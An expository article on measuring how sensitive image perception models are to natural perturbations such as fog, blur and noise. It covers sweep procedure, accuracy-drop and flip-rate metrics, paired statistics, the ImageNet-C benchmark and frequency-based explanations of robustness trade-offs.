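# Measuring how sensitive a perception model is to each type of natural perturbation

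## How a perturbation sweep works and what it measures

A perception model is a program that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a judgement about a scene, such as what object a picture shows, where a pedestrian is standing or what a road sign means. Developers train the model on labelled examples and then score it on a test set of examples held back from training. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test examples the model gets right. A perturbation sweep measures how far accuracy falls under each kind of change to the images, such as fog or a slight rotation. The tester uses the same model and test images throughout and applies one kind of change at a time.

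Suppose a camera system reads traffic signs correctly in 90% of its test images, nearly all of them taken on clear days. That score doesn't measure how the system performs in fog, where it might do almost as well or might misread half the signs. Adding more clear-day images would only make the clear-day estimate more precise. A single extra score for "bad conditions" would help a little, but different problems need different remedies. Foggy training data, another sensor, or a rule against driving in fog would not help a camera whose mount has slipped by ten degrees. The engineer therefore needs to know the drop in accuracy for each type of perturbation. The list of these drops is the model's sensitivity profile.

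Modellers in fields such as climate science and economics examine their simulations in much the same way, changing one input while holding the rest at their normal values. An image has no setting for fog, however, so someone has to build a way to vary it.

### The procedure

The model is f, and f(x) is its answer to the image x. The test set D contains n images x₁ … xₙ with correct answers y₁ … yₙ. A perturbation is a function G(x, δ) that takes an image and returns a changed version of it, with δ controlling the strength of the change. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call such a function a model of natural variation and δ its nuisance parameter. For rotation, δ is an angle; for fog, it could be a density. Each perturbation type k has its own function Gₖ, for which the tester picks a few values of δ, called severities and numbered from mild to strong.

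The sweep itself is three nested loops:

```
record f(x) for every unchanged image x, and the accuracy
for each perturbation type k:
    for each severity s:
        for each image x with correct answer y:
            make the changed image x' = Gₖ(x, δₛ)
            record f(x')
            compare f(x') with y, and with f(x)
        compute the losses for type k at severity s
```

A sweep is simple to code but can take a lot of computation. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. It used 42 perturbation types at three severities each and seven more that are either on or off, such as converting to greyscale, for a total of 133 settings. It also ran each model once on clean images and once with no image. On MMBench, one of its two test sets, each model answered 869 questions in each of the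 135 runs, or 117,315 in total. The 869 questions were a 20% sample, used to limit computation.

The model must stay the same throughout the sweep. If the tester let it adapt to fog, a small drop in performance might come from the adaptation rather than the original model. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which applies the same design to forecasts from faulty sensor readings, formally requires that the model's weights and the quantity to forecast stay fixed and that only the observed input changes. "The model" here includes everything between the camera and the answer, such as the step that resizes the image. Saxena and colleagues kept the question text and the answer format constant while they altered the pictures.

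Holding the dataset fixed serves a similar purpose. When every foggy image is a copy of a clear one, fog is the only difference, and the tester can see which images the model got wrong. If the tester instead compared photographs of signs taken on foggy mornings with others taken on sunny afternoons, the gap between the scores would also reflect the lower sun, different traffic and perhaps different roads. The drawback of using copies is that the fog is artificial, and if it is poorly simulated, the results may not show how sensitive the model is to real fog.

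The change must also leave the correct answer as it was, because the tester scores each changed image against the old label. This can be hard to guarantee. Saxena and colleagues found that mirroring images left to right lowered the accuracy of their nine main models on MMBench by an average of 6.9 points. Some of that drop may well reflect a weakness in the models, but mirroring also swaps left and right and reverses any printed words, so the old label may have become wrong for some questions.

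In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested models that locate a button or text field on a screenshot from a written instruction. They reviewed the samples by hand and kept one only if the target's marked position and the instruction remained correct in all four versions of the screen. Severe perturbations can also make the label wrong by hiding the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out the highest of five noise levels for this reason.

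### Where the changed images come from

For some perturbation types, G is a formula. Robey and colleagues write rotation as G(x, δ) = R(δ)x, where R(δ) is the matrix that rotates the image by the angle δ. To put a coloured background behind handwritten digits, they replace every pixel whose value is 12 or less with the chosen colour. Here δ consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue.

Snow has no such formula. For cases like this, Robey and colleagues learn G from two collections of photographs, for example traffic signs in sunshine and traffic signs in snow. The collections need not show the same signs. A generative network takes a sunny image and a random δ and produces a snowy version. Training minimises a distance between the distribution of generated images and that of the real snowy ones. The network separates each picture into content, which it keeps, and nuisance, which it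 varies, and different values of δ give lighter or heavier snow.

In the examples that Robey and colleagues show, δ has eight components, each between 0 and 1. This works for training, which was their purpose, but is awkward for a sweep because eight numbers do not form a scale from mild to strong. The tester must either construct such a scale or sample δ at random and do without severity levels for that perturbation type.

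Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from pairs, such as the same scene under two different lightings. Their generator g(z, x) takes an image and a hidden code z, and the set of allowed changes is everything it can make from codes up to a certain length:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The radius ε can also serve as the severity level. Paired images are harder to collect than unpaired photographs, but they make it possible to test the generator. Using a real pair held out of training, one can measure how close the nearest image in S(x) is to the real changed image, and how much probability the generator assigns to that changed image. If even the nearest image is far off, the generator cannot produce the real lighting. If the generator can produce the lighting but assigns it a tiny probability, a random sample will almost never include it,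 and the sweep will barely test the condition it is labeled with.

Wong and Kolter prove that the conditional variational autoencoder, a standard kind of generative network, meets both requirements if training goes well enough. Even then, the set may contain unrealistic changes as well as all the real ones. For example, the generator may smudge the lettering on the sign, and the sweep would attribute the resulting errors to the model.

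### Why the direction of a change matters

Two altered images can differ from the original by the same amount but affect a model quite differently. For example, suppose a classifier detects whether the left pixel of a two-pixel image is brighter than the right one. It multiplies the pixel values by the weights w = (3, −3), adds the results to get a score, and outputs yes if the score is positive. For the image x = (0.7, 0.3), the score is 3 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.2.

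Raising the brightness adds t(1, 1) to the two pixels. The score changes by 3t − 3t, which is zero, so it stays at 1.2 for every t. Lowering the contrast instead adds t(−1, 1), which darkens the left pixel and brightens the right. The score becomes 1.2 − 6t and reaches zero at t = 0.2, where both pixels equal 0.5 and the picture is uniform grey. Both changes move each pixel by t, so any measure of size based only on pixel differences gives them the same value, even though only the contrast change affects this classifier's score.

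One can compute a linear classifier's whole sensitivity profile from its weights w, because a small step in direction d always changes the score by w · d. For a deep network, the gradient at an image predicts the effect of a small change to that image, but the gradient differs from one image to the next, and fog changes an image too much for the prediction to hold. The tester therefore has to run the model on perturbed images and count errors.

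Real pixel values have a maximum, say 1, which limits the result in the toy example. Beyond t = 0.3, the left pixel is saturated while the right one keeps rising, so the score falls, reaching zero at t = 0.7, when both pixels are white. Brightness is therefore an easy direction for this classifier only up to t = 0.3. Similarly, every entry in a sensitivity profile applies only to the severities tested.

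### Measuring the loss

Let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and let Σ run over the n images. The clean accuracy and the accuracy under type k at severity s are

A₀ = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

A(k, s) = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(Gₖ(xᵢ, δₛ)) = yᵢ ]

and the accuracy drop, in percentage points once multiplied by 100, is

Drop(k, s) = A₀ − A(k, s)

This is the number most sweeps report, and it is a net figure. Some answers go from right to wrong under the perturbation, others from wrong to right, and the drop is the difference between the two counts divided by n. The flip rate picks up both kinds:

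Flip(k, s) = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(Gₖ(xᵢ, δₛ)) ≠ f(xᵢ) ]

Accuracy loss and flip rate can differ widely. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images by a few pixels and asked a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, multiple-choice questions about them. Of 27,944 shifted copies, 694 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 618 did the reverse, so accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. The flip rate, however, was 6.2%. Right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes account for only 4.7% of the copies, so roughly a quarter of the flips must have been from one wrong answer to another.

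Whether flips matter when accuracy stays the same depends on the use. A video system whose answer flips between frames can be a nuisance even if its average accuracy is unaffected. For a diagnosis, one would mainly want to know how many correct answers are lost. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tests models that tell two kinds of tumour apart in medical scans, so it reports both the flip rate and the share of originally correct cases that become wrong or "unsure". Definitions of a flip also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues count a flip only when a hit becomes a miss or a miss becomes a hit, so clicking on a different wrong button doesn't count.

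If the tester tries several versions of a perturbation on each image, a further measure becomes available, the share of images that flip at least once:

Vulnerable(k) = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(Gₖ(xᵢ, δ)) ≠ f(xᵢ) for at least one tested δ ]

The share of images that flip at least once needs careful handling because it rises with the number of tries. Wani and colleagues report a flip rate per try of 6.2% for shifting and 7.9% for rescaling, so rescaling is harder by that measure. The order reverses for the share of images that flip at least once, which is 16.8% for shifting and 7.9% for rescaling. This is because, as their totals show, they made about eight shifted copies of each image but only one rescaled copy, and with a single try the two measures must be equal. If each shifted copy had an independent 6.2% chance of flipping, about 40% of the images would flip at least once in eight tries. The actual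 share is only 16.8%, which means that the flips are concentrated in a minority of images that flip easily.

Critical severity turns the question round. Instead of the loss at a given severity, it gives the lowest severity at which the loss exceeds a tolerance τ:

Critical(k) = the smallest s for which Drop(k, s) > τ

The tolerance τ should come from the application, and the tester should fix it before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards can make almost any type look like the worst. *SwordBench* includes an informal reading of this kind. For CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, accuracy starts to fall visibly at severity 3 under Gaussian noise and at severity 4 under shot noise, the grain that appears when a sensor collects too little light.

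All of these measures depend on the model's accuracy on clean inputs. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), which averages results over 23 models that answer questions about videos, dirt or drops on the lens glass ("glass occlusion") lowered accuracy by 20.1 points, defocus by 14.1, overexposure by 5.7 and bit errors in the video file by 4.4. Accuracy often fell more on basic questions than on the hardest ones, but *GRAPE-Bench* cautions against concluding that basic judgements are more sensitive, since low clean accuracy on the hardest questions may leave less room to fall.

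Saxena and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by the image's contribution, measured as clean accuracy minus accuracy with no image. This contribution averages 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions that models can often answer from the text alone. A ten-point drop would therefore remove about a fifth of the image's contribution on MMBench and more than four fifths on MMMU-Pro.

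### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model has 90% accuracy on 1,000 clean images, and the tester applies three perturbation types at three severities.

| Perturbation type | Accuracy at severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Mean drop (points) | Critical severity, 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88% | 80% | 60% | 14 | 2 |
| Rotation | 84% | 78% | 72% | 12 | 1 |
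| Brightness | 90% | 89% | 87% | 1.3 | not reached |

Brightness is the easiest of the three perturbations by any measure, but whether fog or rotation is hardest depends on the measure. Fog has the larger mean drop, 14 points against 12, but only because of severity 3; at both milder levels, its drop is smaller than rotation's. Rotation is the first to exceed the 5-point tolerance, with a drop of 6 points at severity 1, compared with 2 for fog. The table supports either ranking, depending on whether an engineer is more concerned about rare, dense fog or about cameras that sit slightly crooked every day.

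The mean drop also implicitly treats all three severities as equally important. If 70% of the perturbed images in service are at severity 1, 20% at severity 2 and 10% at severity 3, the weighted losses are 6.4 points for fog and 8.4 for rotation, which reverses the ranking by average loss even though the model hasn't changed. (Severity 2 of fog and severity 2 of rotation need not be equally hard in any case, as *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) notes of its own corruption levels.) *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, weights the perturbation types equally to keep comparisons transparent, but notes that a deployment with frequent communication delays may call for a different profile from one with poor visibility. It sensibly recommends reporting clean and perturbed scores together, then the profile by type, and then the severity curves, which show whether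 a failure is present from the mildest level or appears only at higher severities.

Real sweeps produce disagreements at least as sharp as the one in the invented example. Saxena and colleagues list the average drops on MMBench for the Qwen3-VL family of models. Zoom blur, the radial streaking produced when a lens zooms during the exposure, lowers the score by 0.55, 4.65 and 10.94 points at low, middle and high severity. Glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels as frosted glass would, lowers it by 6.96, 5.59 and 4.10 points. The mean drops are almost the same, at 5.4 and 5.6 points, but with a 5-point tolerance glass blur is critical at the lowest severity and zoom blur only at the highest.

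Glass blur also does the most harm at its mildest setting. Critical severity can mislead as a summary of such a curve, because readers will naturally assume that every level above the critical one is worse, and here the highest level is back within tolerance. Averages can also hide cases where a milder setting does more harm. *CrowdCC* (2026) tests models that count people in crowds, and their mean error grows with severity for all 23 corruptions. The growth is steep for some, such as defocus of distant people (from 18% to 182% above the clean error), and gentle for others. According to the paper, this trend may not hold for every image or every model.

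None of these figures measures the combined effect of fog and rotation, which may differ from the sum of their separate effects. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), another robot benchmark, first sweeps one factor at a time, then tests combinations.

### How certain is the ranking?

At severity 2 the invented model scores 80% in fog and 78% under rotation. Would rotation still be the harder of the two on another 1,000 images? Because both scores come from the same images, the tester can line them up. Suppose the model gets 740 images right in both conditions and 160 wrong in both. These 900 say nothing about which condition is harder. The gap comes from the remaining 100: 60 that the model gets right only in fog and 40 that it gets right only under rotation. The difference of 20 images is the 2-point gap, and its standard error, the typical amount by which it would vary from one sample of images to another,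 is about

√(60 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.01, or 1 point.

The gap is two standard errors wide, so its 95% interval runs from just above 0 to just under 4 points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired data, compares the 60 with the 40 and ignores the other 900 images. If the two conditions were equally hard, the test gives a 4.6% probability of a split at least this uneven. A common correction for small counts raises that to 5.7%, above the conventional 5% line. Rotation is probably harder at this severity, but the evidence is too weak to justify redesigning a camera mount.

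Pairing the images makes this comparison much more precise. If the tester had used 1,000 images for fog and a different 1,000 for rotation, the standard error would have been 1.8 points and the gap would have meant little. The benefit depends on how much the failures overlap. If the model had been right on 200 images only in fog and on 180 only under rotation, the gap would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be nearly 2 as well. These cases look the same in a table of accuracies, which is a good reason to publish the results image by image.

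Wang and colleagues followed this procedure on 390 matched screenshots, with three models in four configurations each. Shrinking the page to 70% zoom changed 726 of 4,680 outcomes, with 485 hits becoming misses and 241 misses becoming hits. Altering the page's style, including the order of its buttons, changed 698 outcomes, with 378 hits becoming misses and 320 misses becoming hits. When each configuration was tested separately, the zoom effect was significant in nine of the twelve and the style effect in one. Pooling the style results would make the difference between 378 and 320 significant, but it would overstate the evidence because the same 390 screens recur in all twelve configurations, so the 4,680 outcomes are not independent. The counts support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that zoom does systematic harm, while style mostly makes the predictions unstable.

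The bootstrap is a convenient way to check the ranking as a whole. The tester draws 1,000 images from the original 1,000 with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, recomputes the entire profile, and repeats this several thousand times. The share of repetitions in which fog has the largest mean drop shows how stable its first place is. The bootstrap also guards against reading too much into long lists. With 49 perturbation types, as in *VLM-RobustBench*, there are 1,176 pairs to compare, and if all the types were equally hard, about 59 pairs would still pass a 5% test by chance. The order in the middle of a long profile is often unreliable, though the top and bottom are usually safe.

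Many perturbations are random, so each application of noise or frosted glass draws a new pattern. Saxena and colleagues fix the random seed for each image so that anyone can reproduce their numbers exactly. They infer from this that the backwards curves reflect true model behaviour and not sampling variance, which goes a little too far, because a small reversal could still disappear with a different set of 869 questions or patterns. The reversal for glass blur is harder to dismiss because it appears in the averages of both the Qwen and InternVL families.

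### Natural and adversarial perturbations

Everything so far came from a list that the tester could have drawn up without ever running the model. Adversarial perturbations come from a search against the model itself. Someone looks through a set S(x) of allowed changes for the one that maximises the model's loss, a number that is large when the answer is badly wrong:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x)

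In the most studied version, the set of allowed changes contains every change to the pixels whose size, by a standard measure of length, is at most ε. Often ε is so small that a person wouldn't notice the change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines robust accuracy at ε as the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under any perturbation up to that size, and plots it as ε grows. The plot resembles a severity curve from a sweep, but a sweep tries only one or a few fog patterns, while an image counts as correct on this plot only if no allowed change can cause an error.

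In the two-pixel example, the smallest change that brings the score to zero is (−0.2, 0.2), which is the loss of contrast. The natural change and the attack are the same in this case because two pixels allow few directions of change. In a photograph with a million pixels, an attacker can use the model's gradient to adjust each pixel, and the result looks like faint static rather than a natural change such as weather.

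Snow changes the pixels of a street scene far more than any small ε allows. Robey and colleagues note that the additive attack is formally one case of their function, with G(x, δ) = x + δ, but robustness to that case does not by itself carry over to the others. Under natural shifts such as snow and changed brightness, the networks they trained on those variations did significantly better than networks trained against small additive attacks. A model can have good robust accuracy and still fail in fog, and a flat sensitivity profile does not mean that a model can withstand an adversarial attack.

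Papers sometimes class adversarial perturbations as natural. Wani and colleagues include text overlays among their natural perturbations, and the most damaging overlay, with a flip rate of 19.2%, labels an option the model had not chosen as the answer. That is an attempt to mislead the model, and they describe it as a form of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in a model's input. Overlays with random text flipped 6.4% of the answers and empty boxes flipped 4.3%, and these two figures are the better guide to the effect of a stray caption or sticker.

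A tester can also search for the worst case within a natural family, as Robey and colleagues do during training. For each image, they look for the value of δ, and so the particular snowfall, that gives the highest loss, either by trying several at random and keeping the worst or by following the gradient. The result is a valid measurement, but it measures the worst case found rather than the average over snowfalls. Counting the images whose prediction flips at least once is a mild form of this search, which is why eight shifts per image raised the figure in Wani and colleagues' data from 6.2% to 16.8%.

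## ImageNet-C: fifteen image corruptions and the frequencies behind them

The standard list of perturbation types for image classifiers comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A full sweep therefore takes 3.75 million predictions per model.

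The corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (coloured specks that bit errors can cause). The blur group has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness. Each photograph gets its own randomly generated fog, so a model can't do well by learning one fog pattern. The digital group has contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and an elastic transformation that stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture.

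The benchmark's main measure is the corruption error, or CE. Let E(k, s) be the model's error rate under corruption k at severity s, which is 1 minus the accuracy A(k, s). Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

CE(k) = Σ E(k, s) / Σ E_AlexNet(k, s)

They divide because some corruptions are harder than others for any model, and fog often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does. The average of the 15 values is the mean corruption error, mCE. A second version, the relative CE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

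Relative CE(k) = Σ [E(k, s) − E_clean] / Σ [E_AlexNet(k, s) − E_AlexNet,clean]

The numerator of the relative CE is the model's accuracy drop, summed over severities. Both CE and relative CE are usually multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on each for every corruption.

### One network, three rankings

For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's average error and the CE of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Multiplying the two gives ResNet-50's error rate on that corruption, to within about half a percentage point. ResNet-50's error on clean images is 23.9%.

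| Corruption | ResNet-50 error (%) | Drop (points) | AlexNet error (%) | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 77 | 53 | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Glass blur | 74 | 50 | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Shot noise | 73 | 49 | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Gaussian noise | 71 | 47 | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Snow | 68 | 44 | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Zoom blur | 64 | 40 | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Frost | 62 | 38 | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
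| Defocus blur | 62 | 38 | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Motion blur | 61 | 37 | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Contrast | 61 | 37 | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 31 | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| Elastic | 55 | 31 | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Fog | 54 | 30 | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| JPEG | 47 | 23 | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |
| Brightness | 32 | 8 | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |

Impulse noise is the hardest corruption by error rate, glass blur by CE, and elastic transformation by relative CE. JPEG compression changes rank the most across these measures. It lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 23 points, less than any other corruption except brightness, but it has the second-highest relative CE because it lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only 17 points.

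CE compares ResNet-50 with AlexNet on each corruption, which is useful for tracking progress in the field. An engineer usually wants to know which conditions cause ResNet-50 to fail, and the drop is a better measure of that. The maximum CE also differs by corruption. AlexNet already gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise, so no model can have a CE above 108 there, while the limit for JPEG is 165.

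As in any sweep, two corruptions at the same severity level may not be equally difficult. Matching the levels by human performance is one way to put them on a common scale.

ImageNet-C comes as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every noisy image also has some compression damage. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) applied 12 of the 15 corruptions in memory, without saving the images. Their ResNet-50 had almost the same clean accuracy as Hendrycks and Dietterich's (76.2% against 76.1%), but its error under impulse noise was 58%, compared with 77% for theirs. The hardest of the 12 was zoom blur, at 63%. Compression may not explain the whole gap, because the networks were trained separately. Still, a tester who compares a new model's in-memory results with published results from the files could easily credit the model with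 an improvement it doesn't have.

### Have models become more robust?

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while the relative mCE rose slightly to 105. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because it is more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed. Some later designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

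They found more fragility in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, made of sequences in which a photograph changes very slightly from frame to frame. As the scale of the picture drifted, a smaller network, ResNet-18, changed its answer between 15.6% of neighbouring frames. (The "Flip Rate" in their tables is this probability divided by AlexNet's, so it isn't the flip rate defined earlier.)

Scores have improved since then. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use, with 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers trained the encoder without labels, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The encoder and classifier together scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. That is more than two thirds below ResNet-50's result on either scale, whether its mCE of 76.7 or its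 average error of about 61%.

Clean accuracy no longer predicts these scores well. In 2019, networks with similar clean error had fairly similar CEs. In the *DINOv3* comparison, EVA-CLIP, another very large encoder, is only half a point behind DINOv3 on clean images (87.9% against 88.4%) but scores 33.0 on ImageNet-C. SigLIP 2 is slightly ahead on clean images and scores 30.0. These scores are averages, so an engineer can't tell from them whether the remaining errors come from fog or blur.

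A better training recipe can also lower mCE without a larger model. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists an mCE of 76.7 for ResNet-50 with ordinary training and 66.5 for the same architecture with a modern recipe of stronger image alterations and better optimisation.

### Splitting a picture into frequencies

Yin and colleagues studied spatial frequencies to find out why noise is so much harder than fog for one network, and whether it would be for another. The Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry things like shading and large shapes, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail.

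A row of four pixels is enough to show why frequency might matter. The patterns (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 both have length 1, but the first is a slow wave and the second is the fastest wave that four pixels can hold. If a model first averages the pixels in pairs, adding the fast wave to the row has no effect because it averages to (0, 0), while adding the slow wave changes the averages by (0.5, −0.5).

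Yin and colleagues made a sweep out of this. Let U(i, j) be the wave pattern at position (i, j) in the frequency grid, scaled to length 1. For each image X they compute

X′ = X + r · v · U(i, j)

where v is the size of the change, the same for every frequency, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They do this separately for each colour channel, record the model's error rate, and move on to the next (i, j). Plotting the errors on the grid, with the lowest frequencies in the middle, gives a Fourier heat map.

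For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, they set v to 4, which changes a pixel by about 4/32 = 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested 1,000 images at each frequency. For ImageNet, they set v to 15.7, used the whole validation set, and plotted the central 63 × 63 frequencies. Each heat map is a sensitivity profile with thousands of entries. Because every pattern has the same size, the entries share a common scale, which ImageNet-C lacks. But no camera produces a single pure wave, so relating these results to fog and blur requires a separate argument.

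To find which frequencies each corruption changes, Yin and colleagues subtracted each original image from its corrupted copy and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. Since natural pictures have most of their strength at low frequencies, noise obscures the fine detail first. Fog and contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Most of the blurs count as high-frequency corruptions because they remove fine detail and leave the coarse structure intact.

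### Why training on noise made fog worse

An obvious remedy for a hard direction is to add it to the training data. Yin and colleagues trained networks on images with added Gaussian noise and compared them with networks trained ordinarily, adversarially (on small worst-case changes), or with AutoAugment. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image operations chosen by an automatic search for clean accuracy. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark includes both as corruptions. The accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark, are averages over five severities.

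| Test condition | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 84.9% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
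| Average of all 15 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE (ordinary = 100) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Noise training raised accuracy under shot noise by almost 25 points but lowered it under contrast changes by just over 25. Fog went from one of the easiest conditions to one of the hardest. On ImageNet, too, accuracy rose from 45% to 70% under Gaussian noise but fell from 57% to 47% under fog and from 44% to 36% under contrast changes.

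In the two summary rows, adversarial training raises average accuracy by 3.7 points but worsens mCE by 8. The mCE is based on ratios of errors, so it rises sharply when the error on fog nearly triples, from 10% to 27%. For someone choosing between the two networks for a foggy port, the fog row is more useful than either average.

Yin and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on noise learns to disregard fine detail, which noise has made unreliable, and relies more on coarse structure, which fog and contrast disturb. Their heat maps fit this account. The network with ordinary training was sensitive to nearly every frequency except the very lowest. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive at high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive at the lowest.

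A more direct test forces the frequency preference on the network without any noise, by putting a filter in front of an ImageNet classifier in both training and testing. With a filter that passes only low frequencies, accuracy in fog fell from 57% to 40%. With one that removes the lowest frequencies, it rose to 65%, but accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 45% to 40%. This is good evidence that frequency preference is involved in the trade-off.

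A corruption's average strength at each frequency doesn't fully determine how it affects a network, as an experiment by Yin and colleagues shows. They trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Its accuracy at the highest fog severity dropped from 74% to 46%, and it did worse at every other severity as well. They suspect that because natural images keep most of their information in low frequencies, a network can learn to ignore fine detail but can hardly do without coarse structure. Fog noise also lacks the coordination between waves that forms a cloud in real fog, because the spectrum doesn't record how waves line up with one another.

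Other remedies aimed at one corruption have also backfired. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program on the images before classification, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the program smoothed away detail in images that had no noise to remove.

### What later work has found

Recent heat maps still show gains in one frequency band alongside losses in another. *FastDINOv2* (2025) changed the order in which a DINOv2-family encoder is trained on different frequencies. The resulting encoder was less sensitive than the original at low-to-mid frequencies and more sensitive at mid-to-high ones. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses heat maps to compare networks with most of their connections removed, but leaves open whether stability on its CIFAR-10 heat maps explains robustness to corruptions of larger images.

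*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured which frequencies two versions of InternVL 3, a model that answers questions about pictures, detect best. It then added noise of equal size to one frequency band at a time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands the models detected best, which supports the idea that a model is vulnerable to noise in the frequencies it relies on.

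Models rely on different frequencies depending on what they have to classify. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 on tissue samples, fabrics, ground surfaces and other subjects where fine texture should determine the class. The networks nonetheless relied mostly on a few low-frequency components, such as shading. The mildest level of fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70%, while a mild Gaussian blur had little effect. The same fog barely affected ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

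This supports the frequency account, but it also means that the corruptions that are hard for a model can't simply be looked up in a table, because they depend on the dataset. Fog is among the easier corruptions for ResNet-50 on ImageNet but severely lowers its accuracy on fabrics. Şirin and colleagues also removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images, which raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Some of that gain may not come from better learning, because they removed those frequencies after adding the fog and so removed part of the fog.

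Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found less interaction between corruptions than Yin and colleagues had. They further trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, on 10,000 images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 65% to as much as 75%. Training on either corruption barely changed accuracy on the other or on clean images.

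Gao and colleagues describe blur as low-frequency and noise as high-frequency, so they interpret the result as a failure to transfer between families. Under Yin and colleagues' definition, both are high-frequency, so some transfer should have occurred. It did in 2019, when training on noise raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under Gaussian blur from 73% to 79%. The new result is therefore weak evidence against the frequency account. It doesn't test the most striking claim, because Gao and colleagues didn't include fog or contrast. A short round of extra training may also change a network's biases less than training from scratch on noise does. Yang and colleagues cite another reason for caution, a large 2024 evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper that did not support several explanations of robustness based on networks' biases.

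### When the training data resemble the test

AutoAugment did best in Yin and colleagues' comparison, and they took this as a sign that varied training gives general robustness. But AutoAugment trains the network on altered copies of its images, called augmentations, and it may have done well because some of these resemble the test corruptions.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) start with a common augmentation that lays shifted copies of an image on top of each other. The result looks much like motion blur, but a rule against training on the test corruptions wouldn't exclude it because no one would call it motion blur. Networks trained this way did much better on motion blur than networks trained on changes of colour.

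To measure the resemblance, they passed original and altered images through a trained network and took the average change in its last hidden layer as each alteration's signature. They then drew 100,000 samples from an augmentation method and measured the distance from the corruption's signature to the nearest sample's signature. They used the nearest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

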